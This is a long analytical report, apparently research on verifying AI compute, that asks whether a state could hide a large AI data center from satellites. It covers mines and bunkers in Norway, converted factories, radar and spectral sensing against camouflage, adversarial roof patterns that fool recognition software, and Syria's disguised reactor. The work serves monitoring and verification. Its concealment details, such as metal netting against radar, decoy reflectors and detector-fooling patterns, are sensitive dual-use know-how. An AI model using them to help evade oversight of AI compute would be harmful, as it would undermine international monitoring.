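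Much less capacity is in operation there. The site had 10 MW running when an investment fund bought a majority stake in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*. In March 2026, a new investor, 3i Infrastructure, listed 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction. 3i Group's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a July filing to Norway's competition authority, rounds both figures to 40 MW. If AI chips used all of the capacity now online, it would support roughly 40,000 H100e by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio. AI chips probably use some of it, since the filing lists developers training large language models among the typical customers.

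Lefdal also put its transformers underground, in separate halls deep in the mountain, when it connected to the regional 132-kilovolt grid to expand from 20 to 80 MW. In Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, the company's marketing chief, Mats Andersson, says the main reason was protection from intruders and drones. So a commercial owner has already moved the halls, cooling and transformers out of sight, and may have saved money by doing so. Andersson told Capacity Media that building in the mine costs 40 to 50 percent as much as building above ground. That is a sales claim, and the saving depends on having a suitable mine beside cold, deep water.

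Green Mountain's data center at Rennesøy, near Stavanger, is smaller but better documented. It occupies an ammunition store that NATO left in 1997. The local municipality took over the site and leased it to the company, according to DLA Piper (2026). Green Mountain's *SVG-Rennesøy* describes six halls in the mountain, each containing a two-story concrete building, and a maximum IT capacity of 25 MW. Cooling water flows in by gravity from a depth of 100 meters in the fjord, where it stays at 8 °C all year.

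According to Green Mountain's application for an emissions permit, *Søknad om utslippstillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2025), the site has no outdoor chillers, but ten diesel generators stand in the open, each with its own chimney, and other facilities line the quay. The company installed seven of the generators between 2013 and 2021 and three more in 2024, so someone comparing old and new images could have noticed that the site was growing. Otherwise it would look like a small, fenced industrial quay at the end of a road. About 40 people work there, and Lefdal has about 47 employees, so an analyst could learn little from the number of parked cars at either site.

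The application also shows a limit on how far analysts can rely on permits. Green Mountain asked the authorities to withhold parts of it, citing competition and Norway's security law, and the generators' power is blacked out in the public version. A follow-up letter to the county governor, *Svar på forvaltningsmelding* (Follaug, 2025), describes the cooling water, but the capacity and flow are also blacked out, leaving only the 10 °C by which the water warms. These deletions protect little, because Green Mountain advertises the 25 MW on its website, and anyone can calculate that removing this much heat takes about 0.6 cubic meters of water per second. Still, the permit would expose a false tower count at Omaha, while the Norwegian equivalent omits the useful numbers, even though the owner is an ordinary company in an open country.

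Neither owner had to dig most of the space. A state without a suitable mine or bunker would have to, and the excavated rock would be hard to hide. Green Mountain's halls cover 13,600 square meters. Digging that area to a height of 8 meters would remove more than 100,000 cubic meters of rock, which would take up even more room once broken.

### A factory in Memphis and a printing plant in Chicago

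xAI's first Colossus site shows how quickly an existing building can become a data center. The company moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis and says it built the first phase in 122 days. Analysts looking for new construction would have had about four months to notice the work, compared with around two years for a large site built from nothing. They also wouldn't have seen a new hall, because the factory already appears in the April 2023 image on which the local utility later marked the substations.

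The conversion hid little else. Colossus has grown to about 340 MW of IT power, and xAI had to surround the old factory with gas turbines, chillers and cooling towers. Electricity supply was the biggest obstacle, because the existing substation next door could supply only 8 MW and xAI needed two new ones. The public could also find the site without satellites, since xAI and the utility both talked about it openly.

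City buildings can obscure a data center's purpose even when its equipment is visible. The Lakeside Technology Center in Chicago is a former printing plant in a dense neighborhood, and a passerby couldn't tell from its walls that it holds a data center. But the Federation's analyst uses an overhead picture of it to show what chillers look like. An old telephone exchange would be even harder to identify. It has always needed cooling, backup generators and steady power, so an analyst would learn little from a few more units on its roof. The Federation's guide concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, partly because smaller data centers inside existing buildings may lack the features it describes.

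### Dylan Patel's aluminum mill

The Memphis factory had made kitchen appliances, so it needed new substations to power a data center. A state could avoid building them by choosing a factory that already uses enormous amounts of power. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, made this point about aluminum on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2024, though people sometimes repeat it as a remark about a steelworks.

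When the host asked how long China would need to build the world's largest AI data center, Patel added that he didn't think outsiders would notice it. He said China was building so many factories that a gigawatt was "like a drop in the bucket," and that hiding one would be "very easy." He believed that the world's largest aluminum mill was in China and used more than 5 gigawatts. If it switched from aluminum to AI, he said, "I don't know if we could tell," because China could build ten other mills to replace the lost metal.

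This was an expert's untested speculation, but the argument about electricity is sound. A smelter runs day and night at nearly constant power, as a busy AI data center does, so the switch would barely show in its electricity consumption. The site already has the high-voltage lines and much of the substation that a data center needs. A steelworks would often be worse cover because electric arc furnaces melt scrap in batches, which makes their power demand fluctuate.

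Imagery analysts could still notice that a smelter had been converted to a data center. About half of a smelter's electricity goes into separating aluminum from oxygen, and that energy leaves the site stored in the metal, so a data center using the same power would release about twice as much heat there. Smelting halls shed heat through long roof vents, which would help disguise warm exhaust, but cooling the chips would also take fans or pumped water. Deliveries of raw material and shipments of metal would stop. The ten replacement mills would keep China's production figures steady, but they wouldn't bring traffic back to the old one.

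A partial conversion would be much harder to spot, and by Patel's own estimates it would probably supply enough power. He estimated that China was legally receiving more than a million of Nvidia's H20 chips a year, and put the total power for each H100, a more powerful chip, at 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Even at the higher rate, a million chips would need 1.4 gigawatts, about a quarter of the mill's power. The owner could close some of the smelting halls and keep the rest working, so an analyst would have to notice a change in one part of a huge plant that was still processing ore and giving off heat.

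The other guest, Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry, objected that gathering so many chips in one place would draw attention and invite sabotage. Patel doubted that sabotage would be so simple. Attention is a more serious problem, because the owner has to obtain a million chips, and sales records or an informant could lead analysts to the mill even if its appearance didn't.

SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, now sells site-by-site estimates of data centers in China, so it can evidently find many of the ordinary ones. The remark could still be right, because it was about a plant that everyone already knows and has no reason to examine again.

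### How much each design takes out of view

The table gives the largest capacity found for each design among the sites above.

| Design | Power reached | Removed from the overhead view | Still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halls cooled directly by air | 1,037 MW (New Carlisle) | Chillers and cooling towers, at most buildings | Halls, generators, roof chimneys |
| Indoor water-cooled chillers | Common at large sites | Chillers | Cooling towers |
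| Covered substation | Common in China | Transformers and switchgear | A plain building and its power lines |
| Mine or mountain hall with fjord water | About 40 MW (Lefdal) | Halls and cooling equipment, and Lefdal's transformers | At Rennesøy, generators and quay buildings |
| Converted factory | 340 MW (Colossus) | Construction of the main hall | Substations, turbines, chillers and towers |

The gigawatt site is easy to find, but its power capacity is hard to estimate from its cooling equipment. The sites that hide their halls are about 1/25 the size, though Lefdal, at 40 MW, is still four times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable by satellite. If Lefdal's owners fill the mine to the 200 MW they say is possible, it will be much stronger evidence of what a state could put underground.

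A state could combine many of these features. It could put the halls and transformers in a mine, as Lefdal has, bury the last stretch of the power line, and keep the generators inside with only their exhaust pipes outside. The commercial sites leave such equipment in the open partly because their owners had no reason to pay to hide it, so the last column of the table overstates what a determined owner would have to leave visible.

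It is also unclear whether the existing sites would have stayed unknown for long, because their owners advertised them to customers and the analysts who studied them mostly knew the addresses already. A better and fairly inexpensive test would be to give analysts recent images of Norway's west coast, without access to the companies' websites, and see whether they can find Lefdal and Rennesøy.

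## Trials of radar and spectral imaging against camouflage

The halls at Lefdal and Rennesøy lie behind solid rock, which no satellite sensor can penetrate. The owner of a data center above ground would have to hide equipment under roofs, nets or paint, and a covering that hides it from an ordinary camera may not hide it from radar or a spectral sensor. Most published trials of these sensors involve vehicles parked among plants. The trials are good evidence about nets, paint and foliage, but weaker evidence about a data center disguised as a factory, because data centers and factories are made of much the same materials.

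### How radar makes a picture

A radar satellite sends thousands of microwave pulses a second toward the ground on one side of its path. The delay before each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. To separate two objects whose distances from the satellite differ by half a meter, the radar has to distinguish echoes arriving about 3 billionths of a second apart.

Working out where an echo came from along the satellite's path is harder. With a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters, the beam from a 3-meter antenna spreads to about 6 kilometers by the time it reaches the ground 600 kilometers away. Synthetic-aperture radar gets around this by recording echoes from each spot many times as the satellite flies past. The distance to the spot changes slightly from pulse to pulse, in a pattern that depends on where the spot is, and a computer uses that pattern to locate it. The finer the detail,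 the longer the stretch of path it needs:

Path length = wavelength × distance ÷ (2 × resolution)

0.031 m × 600,000 m ÷ (2 × 0.5 m) ≈ 19 km

The satellite covers that in about two and a half seconds.

The brightness of a spot in a radar image depends on how much of the pulse returns to the satellite. Calm water and smooth pavement look dark because they reflect the pulse away, as a mirror would. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle, such as a wall and the ground, send the pulse back toward its source after two bounces. Three surfaces that meet like the inside corner of a box do this for pulses arriving from a wide range of directions. Metal reflects nearly all of the wave, so metal edges and corners are the brightest things in most radar images. A yard of chillers, transformers and steel frames has hundreds of these edges and corners.

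Tall objects look distorted in radar images because radar places them by their distance from the satellite. The top of a wall facing the satellite is closer to it than the foot, so the top appears shifted toward the satellite, an effect analysts call layover. For a satellite looking 37 degrees away from vertical, the roof edge of a 20-meter hall would appear about 26 meters out of place.

### Which coverings stop radar

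Layover has contributed to the popular misconception that radar satellites can see into buildings. In December 2020 the radar company Capella Space released images of Tokyo in which the skyscrapers looked transparent, and news stories reported that its satellites could see inside. ZME Science, for example, wrote that the radar could penetrate "even some types of buildings." Capella Space's *No, SAR Can't See Through Buildings* (2020) explains that the towers looked transparent because echoes from several of them overlapped in the image. The company was answering fears about privacy, so it had a reason to play down what its radar can do, but physics supports its claim that radar can't see through buildings. In aluminum, a 3.1-centimeter wave loses about 70 percent of its strength within a thousandth of a millimeter. Thick concrete absorbs most of the wave, and the steel bars inside scatter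 much of the rest.

Radar can pass through dry fabric and some thin plastics. Bischoff, Ghail and colleagues report in *Photographic feature* that it passes through the non-metallic tent roof of London's O2 Arena, so their measurements there show the movement of the structures underneath rather than that of the tent. If an owner put a fabric canopy over a row of chillers, an ordinary satellite photograph would show only the canopy, but a radar image would probably show the chillers.

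The owner could fix this by weaving metal into the covering. A conductive net with holes a few millimeters wide blocks a 3.1-centimeter wave almost as well as a solid sheet, just as the perforated screen in a microwave oven's door keeps the microwaves in. The holes also let through the air that the cooling equipment needs. The net would show up on radar, but so do the metal roofs common on factories.

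Teague and colleagues conclude that neither radar nor optical satellites can directly detect a data center on the seabed, because a submerged object returns almost no echo. They consider both kinds of satellite useful while the owner is installing it. Analysts could watch the shipyard, use radar to identify the type of each vessel at sea, and look for ships that have switched off their identification transponders.

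### Corner reflectors

Engineers test radars with corner reflectors, which are three metal plates joined at right angles. Doerry (2008), in *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing*, gives the strongest echo from one with triangular plates:

σ = 4πa⁴ ÷ (3λ²)

Here *a* is the length of the edges where the plates meet and λ is the wavelength. The result, σ, is the radar cross-section, which expresses the strength of an echo as an area. For edges of half a meter and a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters:

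4π × (0.5 m)⁴ ÷ (3 × (0.031 m)²) ≈ 270 m²

A metal ball would need to be more than 18 meters across to return the same echo as a reflector with half-meter edges. The echo grows with the fourth power of the edge length, so doubling the edges to one meter makes the echo 16 times as strong, or about 4,400 square meters. A few cheap reflectors could therefore give an inflatable dummy as strong an echo as a large metal machine.

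The reflector has to face roughly toward the satellite. If one plate lies flat on the ground, the echo is strongest when the pulse arrives about 35 degrees above the horizontal, and it falls to half at the edge of a cone 40 degrees wide around that direction. In the London study, the satellite's pulses arrived more steeply, at about 53 degrees. By Doerry's formula for other angles, the half-meter reflector would still have had a radar cross-section of about 160 square meters. Pulses from a satellite passing on the other side would hit the backs of the plates, so a convincing false target would need reflectors facing several ways.

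A reflector can return a strong echo without reproducing the shape of real equipment. In a radar image with half-meter detail, it looks like a single bright point, while a chiller the size of a shipping container returns a row of echoes from its edges, fan housings and pipes. Reflectors are better at fooling a coarse radar, which would blend these echoes into a pixel or two.

### Comparing one pass with another

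A radar satellite also records the phase of each echo, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. If the satellite returns to nearly the same position and nothing on the ground has moved, the phases in the two images will match apart from a smooth shift. Coherence measures how well they match over a small patch of neighboring pixels:

Coherence = |Σ s₁s₂*| ÷ √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Each *s* is a complex number that holds the strength and phase of one pixel's echo, and the star reverses the sign of the phase. If the phases of four equally bright pixels all shift by the same amount between passes, the coherence is 1. If two of them shift by half a cycle more than the other two, the four terms cancel and the coherence is 0.

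Coherent change detection maps where the coherence between two radar images has dropped. It can reveal fresh digging or vehicle tracks even when the ground looks equally bright in both images. The 2025 review *AI and Remote Sensing for Resilient and Sustainable Built Environments* lists a 2012 study by Bouaraba and colleagues that detected surface changes this way with Italy's COSMO-SkyMed satellites. The method works best on bare ground and in towns. Wind moves leaves and branches between passes, so coherence over a forest is low whether or not anyone has been there.

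Radar coherence may show whether cooling equipment is running, because turning fan blades would be in a different position on every pass. But the grilles and housings around the fans don't move and may return most of the echo. This would be easy to test at a site like Abilene, where the owner announces when each building opens.

Radar interferometry uses the phase shift itself to measure how far the ground has moved toward or away from the satellite. The pulse travels both ways, so the shift is:

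Phase shift = 4π × movement ÷ wavelength

At a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters, a movement of 1 millimeter shifts the phase by about 23 degrees, and 15.5 millimeters shifts it by a full cycle. Larger movements are ambiguous in a single pair of images because the phase returns to zero after each cycle, but an analyst with a long series of images can follow them step by step.

### Ground movement above tunnels

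Bischoff and colleagues used radar to measure ground movement above London's Crossrail project, which dug railway tunnels under the city. They tracked about 1.8 million points in 150 images taken between May 2011 and April 2017, usually 11 days apart. The ground above a cavern at Fisher Street moved by up to 35 millimeters. Work to enlarge Bond Street station lowered buildings north of Oxford Street by 20 millimeters, and the settlement spread from south to north.

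A related study, *Monitoring excavation-related ground deformation in London, UK using SqueeSAR™*, found settlement along the entire length of the Crossrail tunnels. Ground instruments validated the satellite measurements at Bond Street and the Limmo Peninsula. *Integrated InSAR monitoring and structural assessment of tunnelling-induced building deformations* used COSMO-SkyMed images from 2011 to 2015 to assign damage levels to 858 individual buildings along 8 kilometers of the route.

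Settlement from a tunnel extends only tens of meters to either side, according to Bischoff and colleagues, but pumping out the groundwater moved the ground over several square kilometers. A state that dug a hall below the water table might reveal it by draining the surrounding rock, even if the hall itself was too deep to leave a trace at the surface.

London is close to ideal for this method, however, because the city is full of hard, still surfaces that reflect radar the same way on every pass, and its tunnels run mostly through clay and other soft ground. Hard rock sags much less above a cavern. Even so, a 2011 study by Strozzi and colleagues detected both subsidence and uplift above a water tunnel in metamorphic rock in the Swiss Alps, according to *Multi-Temporal InSAR Structural Damage Assessment* (Milillo, Giardina and colleagues, 2018).

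Interferometry has also worked at sites that governments keep closed. *InSAR spots a nuclear test*, from the Royal Astronomical Society, describes a study by Meng Wei that found traces of North Korea's underground nuclear test in 2016. Perkins reports that an area 2 kilometers long at the Nevada Test Site sank by about 8 centimeters between April 1992 and June 1993. Nuclear explosions disturb the ground far more violently than excavation does. Researchers also knew which area to examine in both cases, so the results support using interferometry to check a suspected mountain more than to search for an unknown one.

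If an owner reused an existing cavity, as at Lefdal and Rennesøy, interferometry might show nothing when the servers moved in. For a new cavern, the pile of broken rock would probably be easier to notice than a few millimeters of settlement.

### Vehicles in a Swedish forest

The best-documented radar trials against concealed targets use images from CARABAS II, a Swedish airborne radar. Its wavelength is several meters, about a hundred times longer than that of most commercial radar satellites. Leaves and branches are too small to reflect such long waves strongly, so the radar can detect large metal objects beneath trees. The 3.1-centimeter waves used by Capella Space's satellites are about as long as a small leaf and scatter heavily in a dense canopy, although the company lists vegetation among the things that radar penetrates.

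In *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack*, Palm, Alves and colleagues (2022) used 24 of these images, each covering 6 square kilometers of mostly pine forest with 25 military vehicles. The vehicles stood in a different place in each of four rounds. They grouped the images into three sets of eight with the same flight direction and took the median brightness of every pixel in each set. Only two images in a set came from the same round, so the vehicles did not affect the median much, and the result was a picture of the empty forest. They then subtracted that picture from each image and kept whatever stood out.

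This method found 97 percent of the vehicles, with 0.11 false alarms per square kilometer. Over the whole test, that means about 580 of 600 possible detections and about 16 false alarms.

The result depends on the vehicles having moved. A data center would be in the same place in all eight images, so the median would include it and the subtraction would erase it. To find a building this way, an analyst would need a set of images from before construction.

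*2-D Rayleigh Autoregressive Moving Average Model for SAR Image Modeling* (2022) used the same forest data but looked for unusual pixels within a single image, without an earlier one for comparison. This is closer to the problem of finding something that never moves. It found 24 vehicles and raised five false alarms. It detected almost as large a share of the vehicles as the first method, but with several times as many false alarms per image. Many of the errors came from pixels near power lines, which were as bright as the vehicles. Such errors would be less of a drawback for someone looking for a data center.

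Both results come from one type of forest, and the researchers spaced the vehicles evenly, about 50 meters apart, to make them easier to identify. The radar was also on an aircraft, which a hostile country could keep out of its airspace. Even the lower false alarm rate would produce about a million false alarms across a country the size of China, although a searcher could discard most of them because they would be much smaller than a data center.

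### Telling paint and netting from leaves

Spectral sensors can distinguish green paint from leaves because the two reflect invisible light differently. Chlorophyll absorbs red light, while the inner structure of a leaf strongly reflects near-infrared light, so a leaf's brightness rises steeply beyond a wavelength of about 700 nanometers. Ordinary green paint lacks this rise, which is called the red edge.

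Analysts often reduce the difference to one number:

Vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

A leaf that reflects 5 percent of red light and 45 percent of near-infrared light scores 0.8 on the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI). A green paint that reflects 8 percent of red and 12 percent of near-infrared scores 0.2. The index needs only these two bands, so an ordinary multispectral satellite can expose cheap paint. Makers of military nets and paints add pigments that imitate the red edge, the sharp rise in a leaf's reflectance between red and near-infrared. An analyst then needs more bands to find smaller differences, such as those at the wavelengths that water in living leaves absorbs.

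Those smaller differences are harder to detect reliably. *Four-dimensional video imaging via generative deep learning and a diffuser-encoded image sensor* (2026) tested an experimental camera on 50 samples of vegetation and 50 of artificial camouflage. The camera recorded each sample's spectrum and its polarization, the direction in which the reflected light waves vibrate, which depends on the texture of the surface. Software classified 86 percent of the samples correctly using both measurements and about 80 percent using either one alone. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

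With only 100 samples, the margin of error on the 86 percent is about 7 points either way, so the advantage of using both is uncertain. An error rate of 14 percent would be tolerable for checking a suspicious patch of green several times, but far too high for scanning a forest. Training data is also scarce. *HyperCOD* (2026), which describes itself as the first large-scale set of hyperspectral images for detecting camouflaged objects, has 350 images.

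Hyperspectral satellites are also limited by their coarse pixels, which would blend a supermarket-sized roof with the ground around it. Sentinel-2's free images have smaller pixels, and the same roof would cover about 20 of them. These images record red and near-infrared light, so they could expose a roof in ordinary green paint, but probably not one under a good military net.

A camouflage net that matches the surrounding trees in July will be the wrong color in November, and it will also fade over time. An owner could avoid this by planting grass on the roof, which would pass any spectral test for vegetation.

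### Three cameras on a drone

In a more realistic trial, described in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) flew a drone with a 25-band multispectral camera, a polarization camera and a thermal camera. The targets were five types of camouflaged vehicle: metal and plastic tanks, metal and plastic missile vehicles, and a jeep. They stood among trees, on open ground and beside roads and buildings, and each filled no more than about 0.03 percent of the picture. The researchers trained recognition software on four-fifths of the 3,726 sets of images and tested it on the rest.

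| Cameras used | Vehicles found | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 52% | 13% |
| Multispectral | 59% | 8% |
| Polarization | 62% | 8% |
| All three, merged into one image | 64% | 8% |
| All three, by vote | 70% | 10% |

In the vote, the software accepted a detection if at least two cameras agreed on it, or if one camera's result had a confidence score above 0.75.

The thermal camera failed to detect a metal tank. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the weak infrared emission of bare metal. The multispectral camera falsely detected plastic vehicles in patches of mixed vegetation and woodland.

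Even with three cameras and a drone's close view, the software missed 30 percent of the vehicles. Voting among the cameras mainly helped it find more vehicles. The share of false detections was slightly higher than with the multispectral or polarization camera alone, although Wang and colleagues say that voting reduces false alarms. If the cameras' misses had been unrelated, at least one camera would have caught about 92 percent of the vehicles, so a searcher who followed up every detection by any camera might have found many more, but with more false alarms. That could be worthwhile for a rare and important target such as a secret data center, if each alarm takes little effort to check.

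The thermal camera came last here, but it would probably do better against a data center. A parked tank may be no warmer than the ground, while a working data center has to release heat day and night.

### Patterns that mislead recognition software

Searching a whole country requires software, which has weaknesses that human analysts don't share. Researchers have designed colored patterns that make a recognition program overlook an object. They usually develop a pattern by pasting it into digital images and adjusting it until the program's confidence falls. In some studies, they then print the pattern and photograph it.

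Printed patterns usually work less well than digital ones. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns on real cars seen from heights of about 40 and 60 meters. In digital images, a pattern laid around the car worked best, cutting the detection program's confidence by 86 percent, but the printed version cut it by only 57 percent in one test and 25 percent in another. A pattern on the roof cut confidence by 73 percent digitally and by 66 to 80 percent when printed and tested on the street. In a car park, one printed roof pattern cut confidence by only 25 percent.

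Part of the effect may come from covering the car with anything. In the digital images, a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29 percent. Woo and Lee's score for the printed patterns compares them with bare cars, so it would include any such effect. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this more carefully in simulation. For vehicle-detection programs, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof, whatever its design.

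Shrestha and colleagues also printed a pattern, put it on two model cars and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a car with and without it. In the 21 pairs taken within the range of heights they had simulated, the pattern never made the program miss the car. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 percent, which is above the 12.1 percent the simulation had predicted. The test therefore can't show that printing weakened the pattern, though Shrestha and colleagues note that Woo and Lee and an earlier study by Hartnett and colleagues suggest that printing has this effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found a clearer difference between digital and printed patterns, using objects photographed at ground level. Digital patterns lowered one program's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55,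 but with printed patterns it was 0.88.

None of these tests photographed a printed pattern from orbit, where distance might weaken it further. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the pattern's success rate against one program fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 meters to 4 percent at 50 to 63 meters, because the camera blurred its finer parts. A satellite with 30-centimeter pixels would blur a car-sized pattern far more, but a data center's roof has room for a much larger one. A 20,000-square-meter roof fills about 220,000 such pixels, so blurring alone would not protect a program that searches for buildings.

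The owner would still have to guess which program the searcher uses. Shrestha and colleagues tested their patterns on 13 combinations of programs and settings, with widely varying results. After subtracting the effect of a plain object, the highest success rate was about 60 percent, against a program that outlines objects. None of the four vehicle detectors lost more than 2.6 percent of its targets. An intelligence agency could keep its software secret, run several programs at once, or retrain them. The owner couldn't repaint a roof each time without drawing attention.

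Analysts can also detect the camouflage pattern itself. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) pasted ten known patterns onto satellite images and trained a second program to find them. On 1,029 test images, the program's F1 score, which accounts for both missed patterns and false alarms, was 0.999 out of a possible 1. However, it had trained on the same ten patterns and might miss an unfamiliar one. A person would have less trouble, since a large, garish design on a factory roof looks odd. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) tried to make its patterns less colorful, and notes that a pattern covering most of an aircraft would be no better than a camouflage net.

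Color has little effect on radar or thermal images. Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers on runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. A radar image would show the paint as flat runway, without the bright edges and corners of a real aircraft. Similarly, a pattern that hid a row of chillers from recognition software would leave their radar echoes and heat almost unchanged. The most plausible use of such a pattern is to keep the software from flagging a building, so that nobody points a second sensor at it.

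### From vehicles to buildings

A data center is an easier target than a tank in several respects. At half-meter resolution, a building of 2,000 square meters covers about 8,000 radar pixels, compared with roughly 100 for a tank. It also can't be moved. Scientific American reports that Planet's roughly 200 satellites can photograph much of the Earth daily, and that Vantor's ten higher-resolution satellites can return to an important site 15 times a day. One picture a day over two years of construction would total 730. Many would show only clouds, since *Mathematical Problems in Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2010) reports that just one optical image in ten over Europe is cloud-free, but radar could fill the gaps.

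Each image gives analysts another chance to catch a mistake, such as a cover left open for a delivery or a net that stands out in winter. If mistakes appeared at random in just 1 percent of images, an analyst with 300 usable images would have a 95 percent chance of having at least one that showed a mistake. More images would not help if the disguise had a permanent flaw, which the first good image would reveal, or if it had no flaws.

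The bigger difficulty in applying these trials is that nearly all of them test whether software can pick out something artificial among plants. A state has little reason to make a data center look like a forest when it could make it look like a warehouse. Analysts would then be comparing one steel roof with another, and spectral sensors could correctly identify the material without revealing what was underneath. Radar could measure the building's height and the layout of its vents, but those might suit a factory equally well.

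*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled 303 photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage. Most were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained easy to see, but the camouflage hid the details needed to tell similar vehicles apart. This is the closest parallel in the vehicle research to a disguised data center, which an analyst could see clearly without knowing what it was.

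Radar would be most useful if the owner covered equipment such as chillers with a fabric canopy, which radar could penetrate, or added the roof late, because archived images could show the equipment before it was covered. If the builders finished a metal roof and walls first and then brought the equipment in under cover, every later radar image would show only a plain metal building.

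## Past cases of disguised factories and nuclear sites

Between 2001 and 2007, Syria built a nuclear reactor beside the Euphrates River and hid it behind thin walls and a false roof, so that from above it looked like a large, plain box. It is the closest known parallel to a disguised data center, because the reactor would have released about as much heat as a 25 MW site. Other governments have buried nuclear plants, spread fake suburbs over aircraft factories and secretly shipped missiles across an ocean. These cases can be compared by what the owner hid, how, for how long, and what gave it away.

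### The false walls at Al Kibar

Syria's reactor stood in a canyon near Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. US intelligence concluded that North Korea had helped to build it and that it resembled North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a press briefing, explains that the builders finished the main hall, then added outer walls and a roof that changed the building's outline. An earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

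David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, described more of the disguise in a report the following month, which *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008) summarizes. Between them, the two accounts cover most of the features that analysts look for at a reactor:

| Usual sign of a reactor | What Syria did |
|---|---|
| A recognizable outline | Added thin outer walls and a light roof |
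| A tall building | Put much of it in chambers tens of meters underground |
| A cooling tower | Piped river water to an underground tank, with a second pipe back to the Euphrates |
| Ventilation towers | Put slatted openings along the walls, where satellites couldn't see them |
| Power lines | Buried them in trenches |

The missing features misled experts even after Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007. In *Syria's Short Stack*, Acton (2008) admits having argued that the building could not be a nearly finished reactor because it had no stack, the chimney that vents gas from the cooling circuit. US government experts told Albright and Brannan that Syria could have pushed a pipe or small stack through the false roof once the reactor started. That part of the disguise only had to last until then, whereas a data center's disguise would have to work for years while the site gave off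 heat.

One official at the briefing made a similar mistake, citing the lack of power lines as evidence that the reactor was not meant to generate electricity. The conclusion was right, but the missing lines were weak support for it; inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later found buried high-voltage equipment at the site.

Syria also left the site without obvious protection. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) describes no visible security or nearby air-defense missiles, and animals wandering among rubble. After the bombing, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, used this to argue that the site was not nuclear. "Is it logical for a nuclear site to be left without protection," he asked in an interview reported by the Associated Press (2008). Leaving it unprotected made sense if the aim was to avoid attention, but it also made the building easy to bomb.

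### How analysts found it and worked out what it was

American analysts took about six years from their first suspicions to identify a Syrian reactor. In 2001 they had information that North Korean nuclear organizations were working with senior Syrian officials. By 2003 they judged that the work was probably nuclear, but they didn't know where it was happening. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in Deir ez-Zor, searched images of the region, and found a large unidentified building near the river.

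Some news reports said the United States had watched the site since 2001. But Ogle Earth (2008), a blog about satellite imagery, pointed out that Albright and Brannan's report dated the discovery to 2005 and said the building's purpose remained unknown until 2007.

The analysts then checked older images, but the only good ones showed a building that was already complete on the outside. An official at the briefing said it was "hard to figure out" what the building was for. Checking older images might expose a disguised data center, but it failed here because nobody had taken a sharp picture before the exterior was finished.

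In spring 2007 the United States acquired dozens of handheld photographs of the building, taken inside and outside, before and after the false walls went up. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to those in satellite images. They also traced a ventilation duct from a room inside to the window where it came out, then found the same duct in the satellite images. Analysts could tell from the photographs that the building was a reactor, and these matches proved where the photographs had been taken.

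Michael Hayden, then CIA director, believed that analysts would soon have identified Syria's Al Kibar reactor without the photographs. In a speech quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), he credited a foreign partner with identifying it first, but argued that the cooling pipes laid to the Euphrates in spring 2007 would have left little doubt. He had an interest in defending his agency, and the claim is easier to make in hindsight. Pipes between a river and a building could also serve irrigation or a water works, and Syria later claimed that its pumps supplied a treatment plant 5 kilometers away.

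Hayden's view has some independent support. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, searched a commercial image, taken on August 10, 2007, of a large stretch of the Euphrates. They found a tall building about 780 meters from the river and a pump station that could have supplied it with cooling water, and suggested that the building might be a reactor. But they were looking for the target of an air raid that had already been in the news. Other specialists, including IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei, were still skeptical, according to NTI, an American nuclear security group.

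Even with the photographs, the reactor's size remained uncertain. Arms Control Wonk's *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008) reported that several analysts thought it might be much smaller than the one at Yongbyon. The IAEA looked at the site's cooling, much as Epoch AI does with data centers. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) found enough pumping capacity for a reactor producing 25 MW of heat. That was consistent with the alleged size, but pumping capacity, like a count of chillers, only indicates how much heat a site could remove, rather than how much it would produce.

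### The cover-up and the excavation

Syria spent the weeks after the raid removing the evidence. Workers covered parts of the ruin with tarpaulins and did much of the work at night. On October 10 they blew up what was left, which exposed the thick concrete around the reactor to American satellites. They had buried it by the end of the month. The IAEA could not buy any sharp commercial images taken between September 6 and October 24, so it relied on pictures from member states for the most revealing period.

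The IAEA obtained a radar image taken shortly after the raid. According to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the image was consistent with the member states' pictures within the limits of its resolution. The IAEA also established that before the raid, one pipe carried river water to the building and another returned it downstream, while nothing connected the pumps to the treatment plant. After the raid, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the plant. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

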